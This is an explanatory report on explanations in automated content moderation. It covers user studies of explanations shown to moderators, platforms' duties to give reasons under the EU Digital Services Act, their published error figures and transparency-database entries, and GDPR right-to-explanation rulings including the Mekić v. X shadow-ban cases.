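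*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports the same contrast in a test where people checked AI-generated answers against a document. Passages retrieved from the document let them work faster than reading all of it, with about the same quality. A language model's explanation also sped them up, but they trusted it too much and became less accurate. This suggests showing moderators the rule's wording, or the conversation around the comment, before a model's argument for removal.

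Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions, though perhaps less when they come as written arguments. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with crowdworkers on decisions about tutoring. Wrong suggestions misled people whether they came as labels, highlighting or written reasoning. Labels and highlighting misled crowdworkers more than tutors, but the two groups did not differ significantly when the AI gave only written reasoning. Experience may help explain why wrong tags did not make Snapchat's moderators less accurate, but those moderators might not resist a fluent paragraph as well.

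*BiasX* gives an example from moderation, a post joking that in Alabama, a dating site and a family history site are the same website. GPT-3.5 explained that this was a harmless joke about two unrelated sites and missed the implication that people there marry their relatives. Of those who read this explanation, 39.8% judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those with no explanation. GPT-3.5's explanations were correct for 60% of the posts with subtle abuse, and GPT-4's for 80%. Better models make fewer such mistakes, but moderators still have to catch them after coming to expect good explanations.

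Showing people both sides of the argument may help them. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) studied the forms on which users report illegal posts under the DSA. They asked 450 people to choose which German law a post broke. One group saw a single suggested law with a short reason, another saw arguments for and against several laws, and a third had no help. The researchers deliberately made some of the AI's advice wrong, so that it named a closely related law, one that was too broad, or an irrelevant one.

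When the advice was wrong, people who saw arguments on both sides chose the right law more often than those who saw one suggestion, and their mistakes were legally closer to the right answer. The single suggestion sped up decisions when it was correct. However, it did not improve the reasons people wrote in their reports, and sometimes made them worse. For comment B, a two-sided display could show both that the comment applies "vermin" to a person and that it reports what someone else said.

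Concept scores are another possible remedy. They helped people catch a model's mistakes in Bogani and colleagues' email experiment. A person can check a score for "time pressure" against the email itself.

The table compares the explanations that researchers tested on hateful or toxic text. A dash means that they did not measure the outcome.

| Explanation | Speed | Accuracy | Trust or preference | When the advice was wrong |
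|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted words (Carton and colleagues) | removed the delay caused by a prediction | no clear change | agreement with the classifier unchanged | people followed it as before |
| Highlighted words (Meske and Bunde) | – | – | more trust | – |
| General rule (Calabrese and colleagues) | no change | no clear change | 2 of 25 preferred it | no clear change |
| Tagged phrases (Calabrese and colleagues) | 7.4% faster | no clear change | 21 of 25 preferred them | no clear change |
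| Expert-written reasons (Zhang and colleagues) | 4 to 5 seconds slower | better on difficult posts | 78% felt more aware | no wrong explanations in the test |
| GPT-3.5's reasons (Zhang and colleagues) | 4 to 5 seconds slower | no overall change | 77% felt more aware | misled people |

The only explanations that clearly made people more accurate also made them slower. A site could limit the slowdown by showing written reasons only for difficult comments, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. It would first have to identify those comments, and a classifier's uncertainty is a poor guide to which ones are difficult.

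### Choosing in advance when to trust a model

Moderators can also specify where a classifier works well instead of checking each decision. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) had people do this by writing keyword rules. If a moderator adds "vermin" to the list, the site acts on a comment only if it contains that word and the classifier also labels it toxic. AutoModerator would act on the word alone. A classifier that recognises reported speech could therefore remove comment A and leave comment B up.

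The researchers looked for such a method because they had tried a version of their classifier on a Reddit community, and it raised so many false alarms that the moderators asked them to switch it off.

In the experiment, 240 crowdworkers searched old comments for keywords and submitted at least ten each. Half worked with Wikipedia comments like those the classifier had learned from, and half with Reddit comments, on which it did much worse. One group saw only the classifier's labels. A second also saw highlighted words, and a third saw the labels, the highlighted words and a list of the 15 words the classifier relied on most often. A fourth group wrote ordinary keyword rules without help from the classifier.

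On both Wikipedia and Reddit, the combination of rules and classifier had higher precision than the classifier alone. On Wikipedia it also beat ordinary keyword rules. Even "you" worked as a keyword, because the classifier was good at telling personal attacks from ordinary uses of the word. On Reddit, the combination was no better than keywords alone. Moderators therefore need to test the classifier on their own community's comments before they delegate anything.

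Explanations helped people write rules faster but not better. On Reddit, the list of common words led people to choose sets of rules with lower precision than those chosen by people who saw only labels. The list included a swear word that Reddit users often use harmlessly. Of the people who saw the list, 59% adopted that word as a rule, though it was not among the ten most popular choices of people who worked without the classifier. The list accurately described what the classifier relied on, but people seem to have taken it as advice about which words would make good rules.

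Software still makes the individual decisions under this method. In the experiment's design, it takes no action on a comment that contains none of the chosen keywords, however abusive the comment is, so higher precision comes with lower recall.

### How users respond

Studies of users whose posts were removed usually measure whether they understand the removal, accept it and follow the rules afterwards. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) examined 32 million Reddit posts. Users who received an explanation for a removal were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from bots were about as effective in this respect as those from human moderators.

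That study could not show that the explanations caused the change, because Reddit's moderators decide when to give one and may do so more often for users who seem willing to learn. The randomised test of Post Guidance gives stronger evidence that a specific message can help people follow a rule, although users saw its messages before posting.

*Effect of Transparency and Trust on Acceptance of Automatic Online Comment Moderation Systems* (Brunk, Mattern and Riehle, 2019) found that transparency was important for users' trust in an automatic moderation system but did not by itself make them accept it. A user can understand why a filter removed a comment and still think the filter is bad.

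People's trust in a moderation system may depend on control as well as information. Molina and Sundar (2022), in *When AI Moderates Online Content*, showed people mock-ups of a system with a list of the words it used to classify posts. In one version, people could suggest words to add or remove. This made them feel more in control, which increased their trust. People with negative views of machines in general were more inclined to trust human moderators.

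If a classifier uses a dictionary, a suggested word can change the next decision as soon as the site accepts it. A neural classifier has no word list, so showing an editable one beside it could give users a false sense of control.

The German moderators wanted to give users reasons partly because they thought this showed respect and prevented further conflict. They could easily draw these reasons from the words highlighted on their screens. But if the person who wrote comment B learned only that the software had highlighted "vermin", they would not know whether the moderator had noticed "was called".

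## The duty to give reasons for removing content

When a site removes a comment in the EU, the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires it to tell the author why, and most larger sites must also let the author complain. The table shows the stages of a removal, from the site's published terms to the public record, based on the final text published by the Council of the EU.

| Article | Duty | Who it binds | Small companies |
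|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Describe moderation in the terms, including algorithms and human review | all intermediary services, from internet providers to social networks | bound |
| 17 | Send the affected user a statement of reasons | hosting services, which store users' content | bound |
| 20 | Handle complaints, and not solely by automated means | online platforms, which also show that content to the public | exempt |
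| 15 | Publish a yearly report, including indicators of accuracy and error rates | all intermediary services | exempt |
| 24(5) | Send each statement of reasons to a public database | online platforms | exempt |

A small company has fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million. It loses these exemptions if the European Commission designates its service as a very large online platform, one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

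Under the DSA's introductory recitals, a newspaper's comment section can be a minor feature of its news service, in which case the newspaper is not an online platform. It would probably still have to give the author of comment A a reason, but not run an internal complaint system or file a database entry.

### What the terms must say

Article 14 of the Digital Services Act requires a site's terms to describe in plain language the "policies, procedures, measures and tools" it uses for moderation. A site could say that software scores each comment for hate speech and removes those with the highest scores, and that moderators read the uncertain cases. The article does not mention thresholds or word lists, so a newspaper can keep its word list private.

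The site must also apply its terms diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard to users' freedom of expression. A filter that regularly removed reports of abuse such as comment B might not meet this requirement, even if the terms described the filter perfectly.

### A notice for comment A

Article 17 covers demotions, account suspensions and stopped payments as well as removals. The site must send its reasons no later than the day the restriction starts. It does not have to give reasons if it has no contact details for the user, if the content is deceptive mass advertising, or if an authority ordered the removal.

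Suppose a site that counts as an online platform automatically removes comment A, "These people are vermin". The notice below would cover every point in Article 17(3). Its last four rows give details that the article does not require.

| Item | Text of the notice |
|---|---|
| (a) Restriction, territory and duration | We have permanently removed your comment "These people are vermin" in all countries. |
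| (b) Facts and circumstances relied on | You posted it on 4 December under an article about refugees. We found it through our own checks, not a user's report. |
| (c) Use of automated means | Software detected your comment and removed it. No moderator read it first. |
| (d) Law broken, and why | (left out, because the site relies on its own terms) |
| (e) Term broken, and why | Rule 3 of our terms forbids comparing people to animals. Your comment calls the people in the article vermin. |
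| (f) Ways to challenge the decision | You can complain to us free of charge within six months. You can also go to a certified dispute settlement body or to court. |
| Not required: type of model | A neural network scored your comment. |
| Not required: score and threshold | It scored 0.94, and we remove comments that score above 0.9. |
| Not required: word weights | "Vermin" raised the score most. |
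| Not required: error rate | A third of the comments we remove at this threshold break no rule. |

Under (e), the site has to explain why the comment breaks the rule, which is different from explaining why the software flagged it. A moderator or a language model could write this explanation, or the site could fill in a template, without any knowledge of how the classifier works. The site could even send almost the same notice to the author of comment B. That notice would be wrong, but it would contain every required item, and the author would know what to dispute.

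Point (b) may require more. The decision tree in the earlier example removed a comment if it contained a listed word and the user had already had a comment removed. If the site used that tree, the earlier removal would be one of the facts it relied on, so a notice that mentioned only "vermin" would arguably be incomplete.

It is unclear how much detail is enough. Article 17(4) requires the reasons to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible", and specific enough for the user to use the available remedies effectively. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) points out that the standard has no benchmark, which leaves platforms to decide how specific to be. Naming rule 3 and the word "vermin" would probably satisfy it for a four-word comment, but a user who wrote 800 words might reasonably expect the site to identify the offending passage.

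### Complaints and the role of people

The DSA allows software alone to make the first decision, but Article 20(6) requires platforms to have qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints, and not to make them "solely on the basis of automated means". The platform must also give the user a reasoned answer, and reverse its original decision without undue delay if the complaint shows that the content broke no rule.

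The wording is ambiguous because it doesn't explicitly require a person to read every complaint. A platform might have a language model draft the answers while staff check a sample. If nobody checked the answer to a user's complaint, the user could object that the model alone had decided it. That seems the more natural reading of "solely".

Users who lose can take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. This costs them little or nothing, and the platform pays the fees if they win, but the body's decision does not bind the platform. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published in November 2026, found the system operational but still developing. It examined five problem areas, including how platforms exchange case information with the settlement bodies and how platforms tell users that the option exists,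 which the statement of reasons is supposed to do.

### The error rates platforms publish

Article 15(1)(e) requires reports to include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated tools. The Commission has since added the separate precision and recall figures that Wei and colleagues called for: according to *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), Implementing Regulation 2024/2835 requires accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content", along with the method used to calculate them. Very large platforms must break the figures down by official EU language.

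The first reports in the new format cover the second half of 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures from the eight largest social media platforms. At first sight most look excellent. But if a platform's three figures describe the same set of items, they also determine what share of those items broke the rules:

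share = (1 − accuracy) ÷ [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision]

The last column of the table applies this formula to the published figures.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of items that broke the rules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | roughly 7% |
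| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | roughly 75% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |

The platforms can't all have measured the same thing. Facebook's figures are consistent with a calculation over everything people post, where violations are rare. TikTok's are consistent with a calculation over a set of items that nearly all broke the rules. A program that flagged everything in such a set would be about 96% accurate, which is higher than the 91.8% TikTok reported. TikTok's higher reported precision therefore does not show that its software makes fewer mistakes than Facebook's.

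Snapchat's reported accuracy of 84% is inconsistent with its reported precision of 94% and recall of 95%, which together would put accuracy at 89% or more on any set of items. The accuracy figure must come from a different set or a different calculation.

Recall is the least reliable of the three measures, because the result depends on where a platform looks for the violations it missed. YouTube reported that its software found fewer than two in every thousand violations in users' content but almost all violations in ads.

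Breakdowns by language would help an auditor check whether a classifier does worse in Maltese, for example, than in English. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages, and X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Trujillo and colleagues say in one place that LinkedIn broke its figures down by language, and in another that it did so by country.

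The platforms reported all these figures themselves. Facebook's and Instagram's precision is higher in these figures than in Meta's later enforcement report, which also counts reviewers' decisions.

### What the public database shows

Under Article 24(5), platforms send their statements of reasons to the DSA Transparency Database, which the Commission opened in September 2023. The eight largest social media platforms submitted 353 million statements in the database's first 100 days, according to *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023). They submitted 630 million in the second half of 2025. Each entry has 35 fields, including one for whether software detected the content and another for whether the decision was fully, partly or not automated.

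The newest figures, from the study by Trujillo and colleagues, differ widely between platforms. TikTok marked 91% of its statements as fully automated. Pinterest marked 99% as detected without automation but decided partly by software. X marked nearly all its decisions as manual, but it also recorded acting on the content almost instantly, which is hard to reconcile with human review. Facebook and Instagram marked no decisions as fully automated, yet their transparency reports describe extensive automated moderation.

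*Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) reports that the last two discrepancies already existed at X, Facebook and Instagram before the new reporting rules. So an author who wants to know how often Meta removes comments without human involvement will find different figures in two official sources.

The totals often disagree as well. YouTube's report counts about 30 million actions outside advertising that the platform took on its own initiative under its terms, while the database has 170,000. For the same kind of action, Snapchat's report counts 19.8 million and the database 690,000. The two totals are much closer for Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest. Platforms must also submit statements "without undue delay", but half of X's arrived more than 30 days after the decision. LinkedIn's typically arrived the same day.

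Many entries give little information about the reason for a decision. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.58 billion statements from March to October 2024. Platforms put an average of 41% of them in a generic category for content outside the "scope of platform service", compared with 43% when the database was new. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn never filled in any of the optional fields. On one day, TikTok submitted more than 12,000 statements with a moderation date earlier than the content's publication date.

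Specific labels can make the database useful. When LinkedIn's removals jumped on 11 September 2024, Tessa and colleagues could link the jump to election misinformation because LinkedIn had chosen the category for civic discourse and elections. They could not explain most other surges, because the entries were too general.

Over 99.8% of statements cite a platform's own terms and not a law, according to a frequently quoted figure. Such statements can still be specific. The notice for comment A would fall within the 99.8%, and it names both the rule and the word. The larger problem, according to Ranucci and colleagues, is a catch-all category for other breaches of the terms. Any content the terms prohibit fits this category, so a platform can truthfully file comment A under either "illegal or harmful speech" or the catch-all, and the database has no rule for choosing between them. The researchers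 recommend more mandatory fields and different categories for different kinds of service.

Users may receive clear notices even when the database entries are vague. The database omits the removed content to protect privacy, and *Record Sufficiency* (2026) points out that it also omits how to challenge the decision, which the user's notice must include. A study of the notices would be better evidence, but researchers would have to obtain them from users or platforms.

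### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission enforces the DSA against very large platforms, and national authorities supervise most other services. The Commission can fine a very large platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover or accept binding commitments instead (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). Reddit joined the list of very large platforms in August 2026.

The main case on complaints concerns Meta. The European Commission opened proceedings in April 2024 and announced its preliminary view in October 2025 that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively, because people who appealed could not explain why they disagreed or attach evidence. The author of comment B, for example, would have had nowhere to write that the comment was reporting abuse. Ireland's media regulator had passed on dozens of user complaints, according to the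 law firm Slaughter and May. Meta denied breaking the law.

The case ended in a settlement on 30 November 2026. The European Commission announced in *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* that Meta's promises were now legally binding and that the company had four months to carry them out. Meta will add a text box where users can explain an appeal and let them attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Reporting illegal content will take two clicks instead of between 11 and 20.

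These changes let users say more in their complaints, but do not determine who reads them. *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Meta apparently uses automation to handle complaints as well as to moderate posts. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, documented more than 700 reports of restrictions across Europe in 2026. It wants Meta to disclose who will examine the new evidence and what part software will play. If software alone decided these complaints, Meta would be breaking Article 20(6), but the Commission has not found that it is. The Commission told Ströbele Romero that closing the case did not mean Meta complied with all the rules on reporting content. No proceedings on Meta's content moderation or complaint channels remain open.

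Two days after the settlement, the Commission met very large platforms, search engines and national regulators to discuss the database and the transparency reports. The Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* lists topics including category labels, report formats, data quality and inconsistencies between the database and the reports. Researchers had found much the same problems. Participants said they were willing to cooperate, but the Commission's account mentions no deadlines or penalties.

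Users may be able to enforce the DSA themselves rather than wait for regulators. Peers notes that the EU's courts have yet to clarify whether individuals can do so, though a Dutch court ruled in 2024 against X, which had restricted a user's account without explanation.

### Notice laws in the United States

The closest US equivalents to Article 17 are laws that Texas and Florida passed in 2021. Texas requires platforms with more than 50 million monthly US users to tell users why they removed content, allow an appeal and generally decide it within 14 business days. Florida requires a written notice within seven days, with a "thorough rationale" and a thorough explanation of any algorithm that flagged the content. As written, Florida's law requires more than the DSA. The notice for comment A might have to include the score and word weights in Florida, although it could omit them in the EU.

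Platforms challenged both laws under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In 2022, one federal appeals court blocked Florida's explanation requirement, while another upheld the Texas requirement. The first court found that Florida's requirement would probably discourage platforms from moderating at all, because they make so many decisions and faced damages of up to $100,000 per claim.

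In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court set aside both judgments because neither appeals court had considered the full range of services the laws might cover. It told the lower courts to ask whether the required explanations would unduly burden each covered platform's expression. The DSA, by contrast, treats reasons as a way to protect the user's expression.

The Supreme Court did not decide whether states may require individual explanations. In November 2024 the appeals court sent the Texas case back to a trial court to establish which services and features the law covers and how it would affect them. In September 2024 another appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required platforms to report to the state on how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. That decision did not concern notices to individual users, but it suggests that even a requirement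 to publish general reports, like the one in the DSA's Article 15, could face a constitutional challenge in the US.

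## The right to an explanation of an automated decision

Under the DSA, the author of comment B learns which rule the site thinks the comment broke, but not how the software reached its result. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. It applies to moderation because a comment posted from someone's account is personal data. Small companies are not exempt from these provisions.

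### What the GDPR provides

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Software may make such a decision only if the decision is necessary for a contract with that person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A site that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human review, give their view and contest the decision. If the site relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

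The conditions are stricter if the decision uses data about matters such as religion or political opinions, which comments often reveal. The site then needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

| Provision | What it gives the user | When |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 | notice that such decisions take place, with information about their logic and likely consequences | when the site collects the data, or soon after it gets the data from someone else |
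| Article 15 | the same information and a copy of the user's data | normally within a month of a request |
| Article 22(3) | human review and a chance to contest the decision | after the decision |
| Recital 71 | "an explanation of the decision reached" | after the decision |

Only Recital 71 contains the word "explanation". Recitals are introductory passages that help courts interpret a law, but they cannot create a duty by themselves.

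### The dispute of 2017

In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi concluded from this wording that the promised right did not exist. They distinguished between explaining how a system works in general and explaining one of its decisions. Articles 13 and 14 require a site to give the information before it decides anything, so that information can only be general. Article 15 uses the same words, including "envisaged consequences", which also suggests a description written in advance. The drafting history supported their conclusion, because the European Parliament had wanted a right to an explanation in the binding text, but the final version left it in the recital.

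Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They argued that information is meaningful only if the recipient can use it, at least to exercise their other rights under the GDPR. Someone cannot contest a decision without knowing what it was based on. They also rejected the sharp distinction between a system and its decisions, because a full account of a system shows what it does with any given input. For example, anyone who has a site's weighted word list and its threshold can work out why comment B disappeared.

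Wachter and colleagues had the better argument about Article 22, since the legislators had considered including an explicit right to an explanation there and left it out. But that choice does not settle what "meaningful information" means in Article 15, and the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, eventually recognised the right under that article.

### A score can be a decision

The court first had to decide what counts as an automated decision. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, gives lenders a score that predicts whether a person will repay a debt. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

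In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal of a consumer loan in almost every case. The Court of Justice reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, nobody would have to explain the score, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. It also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies even if the person affected does not object.

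The same reasoning could apply to moderation. Suppose a news site buys scores from another company, and its moderators remove almost every comment that scores above 0.9. The score could then count as the decision, even though a person clicks the button. The court did not say how often people must follow a score before they draw on it "strongly". Carton and colleagues found that showing people a classifier's prediction had some influence on them, but probably not enough to meet this standard.

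### What an explanation must contain

The ruling on explanations came on 27 February 2025 and also concerned credit. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian court had already decided that Dun & Bradstreet broke the GDPR by not giving the customer meaningful information about the assessment. The court responsible for enforcing that decision asked the CJEU what Dun & Bradstreet had to provide.

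The Court of Justice held that a company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. It added that providing only the algorithm would not be concise or intelligible enough, and that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. It also held that a company must explain its system even if the system is complex.

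Irion, Leerssen and Metikoš (2025), in *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG en het beroep op gerechtvaardigde belangen*, an expert opinion for a Dutch court, infer that a company must explain how it reached the specific decision in language a non-specialist can follow, and that a general description of its system is not enough. This is essentially the right that Wachter and colleagues had said did not exist.

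Suppose a site automatically removed comment B after a neural classifier scored it 0.93. If the author asks for an explanation, the site could send any of the four answers assessed in the table.

| Answer to the author | Would it probably be enough? |
|---|---|
| "We use automated tools to find comments that may break our rules." | No. It does not describe this decision. |
| A file containing the classifier's code and all its parameters | No. The author could not understand it. |
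| "Our software scored the text of your comment 0.93 for hate speech, and we remove everything above 0.9. It did not use your earlier comments." | Doubtful. It identifies the data but hardly says how the software used them. |
| The same answer, plus "The word 'vermin' raised the score most. Without it, your comment would have scored 0.10 and stayed up." | Yes, if it is true. |

The condition in the last row follows from the word "actually". If "vermin" did not raise the score, the fourth answer would be easy to understand but would not describe the procedure the site applied. The court did not say how accurate an approximate explanation has to be. In a credit assessment, a person can recognise and correct data such as income and age, but the data in a comment are the author's own words, and the likely mistake is in how the software interpreted them.

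### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrets, and an Austrian law generally denied access to information that would reveal one. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that considers some of the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see.

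A company can therefore still withhold secret information, but it can no longer decide alone what is secret enough to withhold. A site might persuade a judge that publishing its full list of banned words would help people evade moderation. Withholding the one word that led it to remove comment B would be much harder to justify, since the commenter already knows every word in the comment.

Before the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had been stricter with companies. Irion and colleagues cite a case about the taxi company Uber in which the court held that the GDPR's exception for copies that would harm the rights of others did not apply to the explanation of an automated decision. Since the judgment, courts have to weigh the competing interests for explanations too.

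### When removing a post counts

Both rulings concerned people who were refused a loan or a phone contract. Whether Article 22 also covers a moderation decision depends on whether a person took part in it and how seriously it affects the user.

When a site sends uncertain comments to a moderator, the moderator's decisions fall outside Article 22 only if the moderator actually reviews the comments. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and found that human involvement was little more than symbolic. A moderator's review would be similarly symbolic if they approved hundreds of removals an hour without reading the comments.

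The effect on the user is harder to judge. In their guidelines, Europe's data protection authorities consider whether a decision could significantly influence someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, whether its effects last, and whether it could lead to exclusion or discrimination. Removing one comment from a hobbyist's account would rarely count as significant. Permanently suspending an account from which someone earns a living probably would, because it cuts off their income and audience. Many cases fall between these two, including that of a Dutch user whose account disappeared from search results for five days.

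### The post that X mistook for child abuse

On 11 October 2023 Danny Mekić posted a message on X, formerly Twitter, about a planned EU law against child sexual abuse material. The post quoted a warning that the law would mean scanning hundreds of millions of people's chats to catch relatively few criminals. It linked to a news article whose headline contained the Dutch word "kinderporno". X's software flagged the post as a possible breach of its policy against child sexual exploitation, and hid the account and its posts from search results without telling him, a practice known as shadow banning.

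The software had mistaken a post about abuse for abuse, as a filter does when it removes comment B. Mekić learned of the restriction only when other users told him they could not find him. On 13 October he asked X for the data it held about the restriction, and two days later he added questions about automated decisions and the logic behind them. X reviewed the post on 16 October, concluded that it broke no rule and lifted the restriction, again without telling him. In mid-November it replied to his request by referring him to parts of its privacy policy. He went to court, representing himself. X did not identify the post that had caused the restriction until January 2024.

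### The ruling of 4 July 2024

X argued that the restriction was not an automated decision, because people had chosen the settings of its detection system. Rechtbank Amsterdam (2024), the city's district court, rejected this because nobody had taken part in restricting this particular account. The court said human involvement requires someone with the power to change the decision to review it and consider all the relevant data. If X's argument had succeeded, hardly any decision would count as automated, since people choose the settings of every moderation system.

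The court also found that the restriction could affect Mekić significantly, because it made him harder to find and reduced the reach of an account he used to promote himself professionally. It added that he might also have been refused entry to the United States if X had reported him to the US organisation that collects reports of child abuse material, but later in the ruling it found too little evidence that X had done so. Because the finding rested partly on a possible report and partly on his professional use of the account, someone who posts for fun and loses a single comment could not count on the same result.

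The court held that X should have told Mekić about the decision when it imposed the restriction, and should have explained the decision's logic and consequences at the latest when he asked. X's privacy policy was not enough, because it described how X might process personal data in general, not what it had done with his. The GDPR requires clear and definite language, and the court wrote that companies should avoid words such as "may" and "possibly". X had to give Mekić information that would help him challenge the decision, such as the factors it had taken into account, and that was complete enough for him to understand the reasons.

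The court described the software as selecting posts that contain certain words. If that is right, one sentence could have explained the decision: "We restricted your account because your post contained the word 'kinderporno'." Mekić had to sue to get that explanation, even though a word filter is about the simplest kind of classifier. An interpretable model would not have helped him while X was unwilling to say what it had done.

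The court found that X had barely supported its trade secrets claim and could not use it to avoid its duties altogether. It also noted that Mekić had not asked for the algorithm X used to examine his post, and that his right of access would not have covered it. That right covered the factors behind the decision, but not the information needed to reproduce it.

The court gave X a month to comply, with a penalty of €4,000 for each day after that. X also had to disclose its reputation scores and labels for the account, as well as the entries in Guano, an internal system that records every action taken on an account in date order. X denied using such scores and labels, but Mekić had produced images of labels on accounts, and the court did not believe X. He lost on some points because he had not shown, for example, that he was on a blacklist or that an outside organisation had contacted X about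 him.

### The ruling of 5 July 2024

A day later, another judge of the same court decided a separate small claim that Mekić had brought over his contract with X and his rights under the DSA. He subscribed to X's Premium service and sought compensation for the days when he did not get what he had paid for. DSA Observatory's *The DSA's first shadow banning case* puts the amount at $1.87.

Rechtbank Amsterdam (2024) found that X had broken the contract, included an unfair clause in its terms, and violated two articles of the DSA. X had argued that Article 17, which requires a statement of reasons, did not apply because the restriction covered a whole account rather than one post. The judge disagreed because a platform could then avoid giving reasons by hiding everything a user had written. X had also failed to give Mekić a suitable way to contact it, as Article 12 requires. According to the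 European Audiovisual Observatory, X had to set one up and pay the compensation.

The two rulings complement each other. Under the DSA, X should have told Mekić what it had restricted and which rule it relied on, without waiting for him to ask. The GDPR ruling gave him access to the labels and records behind the restriction, which a statement of reasons would not normally include.

### What X could black out

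X handed over the Guano records but blacked out large parts of them, then appealed. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on 14 April 2026 (ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2026:961). It read the full records itself and considered each kind of redaction separately, much as the Dun & Bradstreet judgment requires. The table follows the account in the *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) of ICTRecht, a Dutch legal consultancy.

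| What X had blacked out | Could X withhold it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for content unsuitable for work | no | X could not show how disclosing them to this user would help anyone evade its systems |
| Advertising labels | no | they gave a level of reliability and did not reveal how the system worked |
| Spam filter labels | no | there were only a few, some of them out of date |
| Account security data | no | they added little to what Mekić already knew |
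| Technical data | no | X gave only general reasons |
| Exact times of automated actions | yes, but it had to give the day | people running bots could learn how fast X's systems respond |
| Employees' names | yes | they are other people's personal data, and Mekić did not want them |

In nearly every row, X lost because it described a general danger and could not connect it to the specific item. The court accepted only one risk to X's systems, which was specific, and allowed X to withhold just the detail that created it.

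Irion and colleagues had written their opinion for this appeal without payment. They argued that one user's file would be of little use to anyone trying to reconstruct X's rules, because the records contain the results of moderation and not its logic. The argument is convincing for a single file but less certain to hold if thousands of users obtain and compare their files, although the researchers considered that risk limited too.

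ICTRecht's account of the appeal judgment mentions no ruling on Article 22, so the judgment is mainly useful on secrecy. The July 2024 ruling remains the better authority for treating a shadow ban as an automated decision. Claudia van Bruggen (2026), the Dutch state secretary for justice, told members of parliament in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak* that the appeal judgment applied the existing right of access and did not reinterpret it. But she accepted that companies can refuse access only in exceptional circumstances.

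Van Bruggen's answers also show how much enforcement depends on the user. If X did not comply, Mekić would have to go back to court, because the government has no role in a private dispute. The Dutch consumer authority had refused his request for enforcement, and van Bruggen explained that it may consider a pending lawsuit when it sets priorities. The appeal judgment came two and a half years after the restriction, which had lasted five days.

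### The Ghent ruling against Meta

A court in Ghent, Belgium, reached a similar result in 2024 in a case about a shadow ban by Meta. According to BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices*, the court found that Meta had not told the user that it made automated decisions, what logic they followed, or what their significance and consequences would be. Article 15 lists all three of these items.

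Both courts applied the GDPR's rules on automated decisions to reduced visibility, where the user's posts stay online. In both cases, the platform had failed to give even basic information, so neither court had to decide whether a serious attempt to explain a neural classifier would be enough. That question remains open for moderation.

### The Board changes its guidelines

In September 2025 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, published a draft of its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* for public comment. According to Mondaq's summary, *The Digital Services Act and the GDPR*, removing content or suspending an account could be a solely automated decision under the draft. A platform that made such decisions without human involvement would then need one of the exceptions in Article 22 and additional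 safeguards. The Board also warned that on a very large platform even a low error rate can affect tens of thousands of people.

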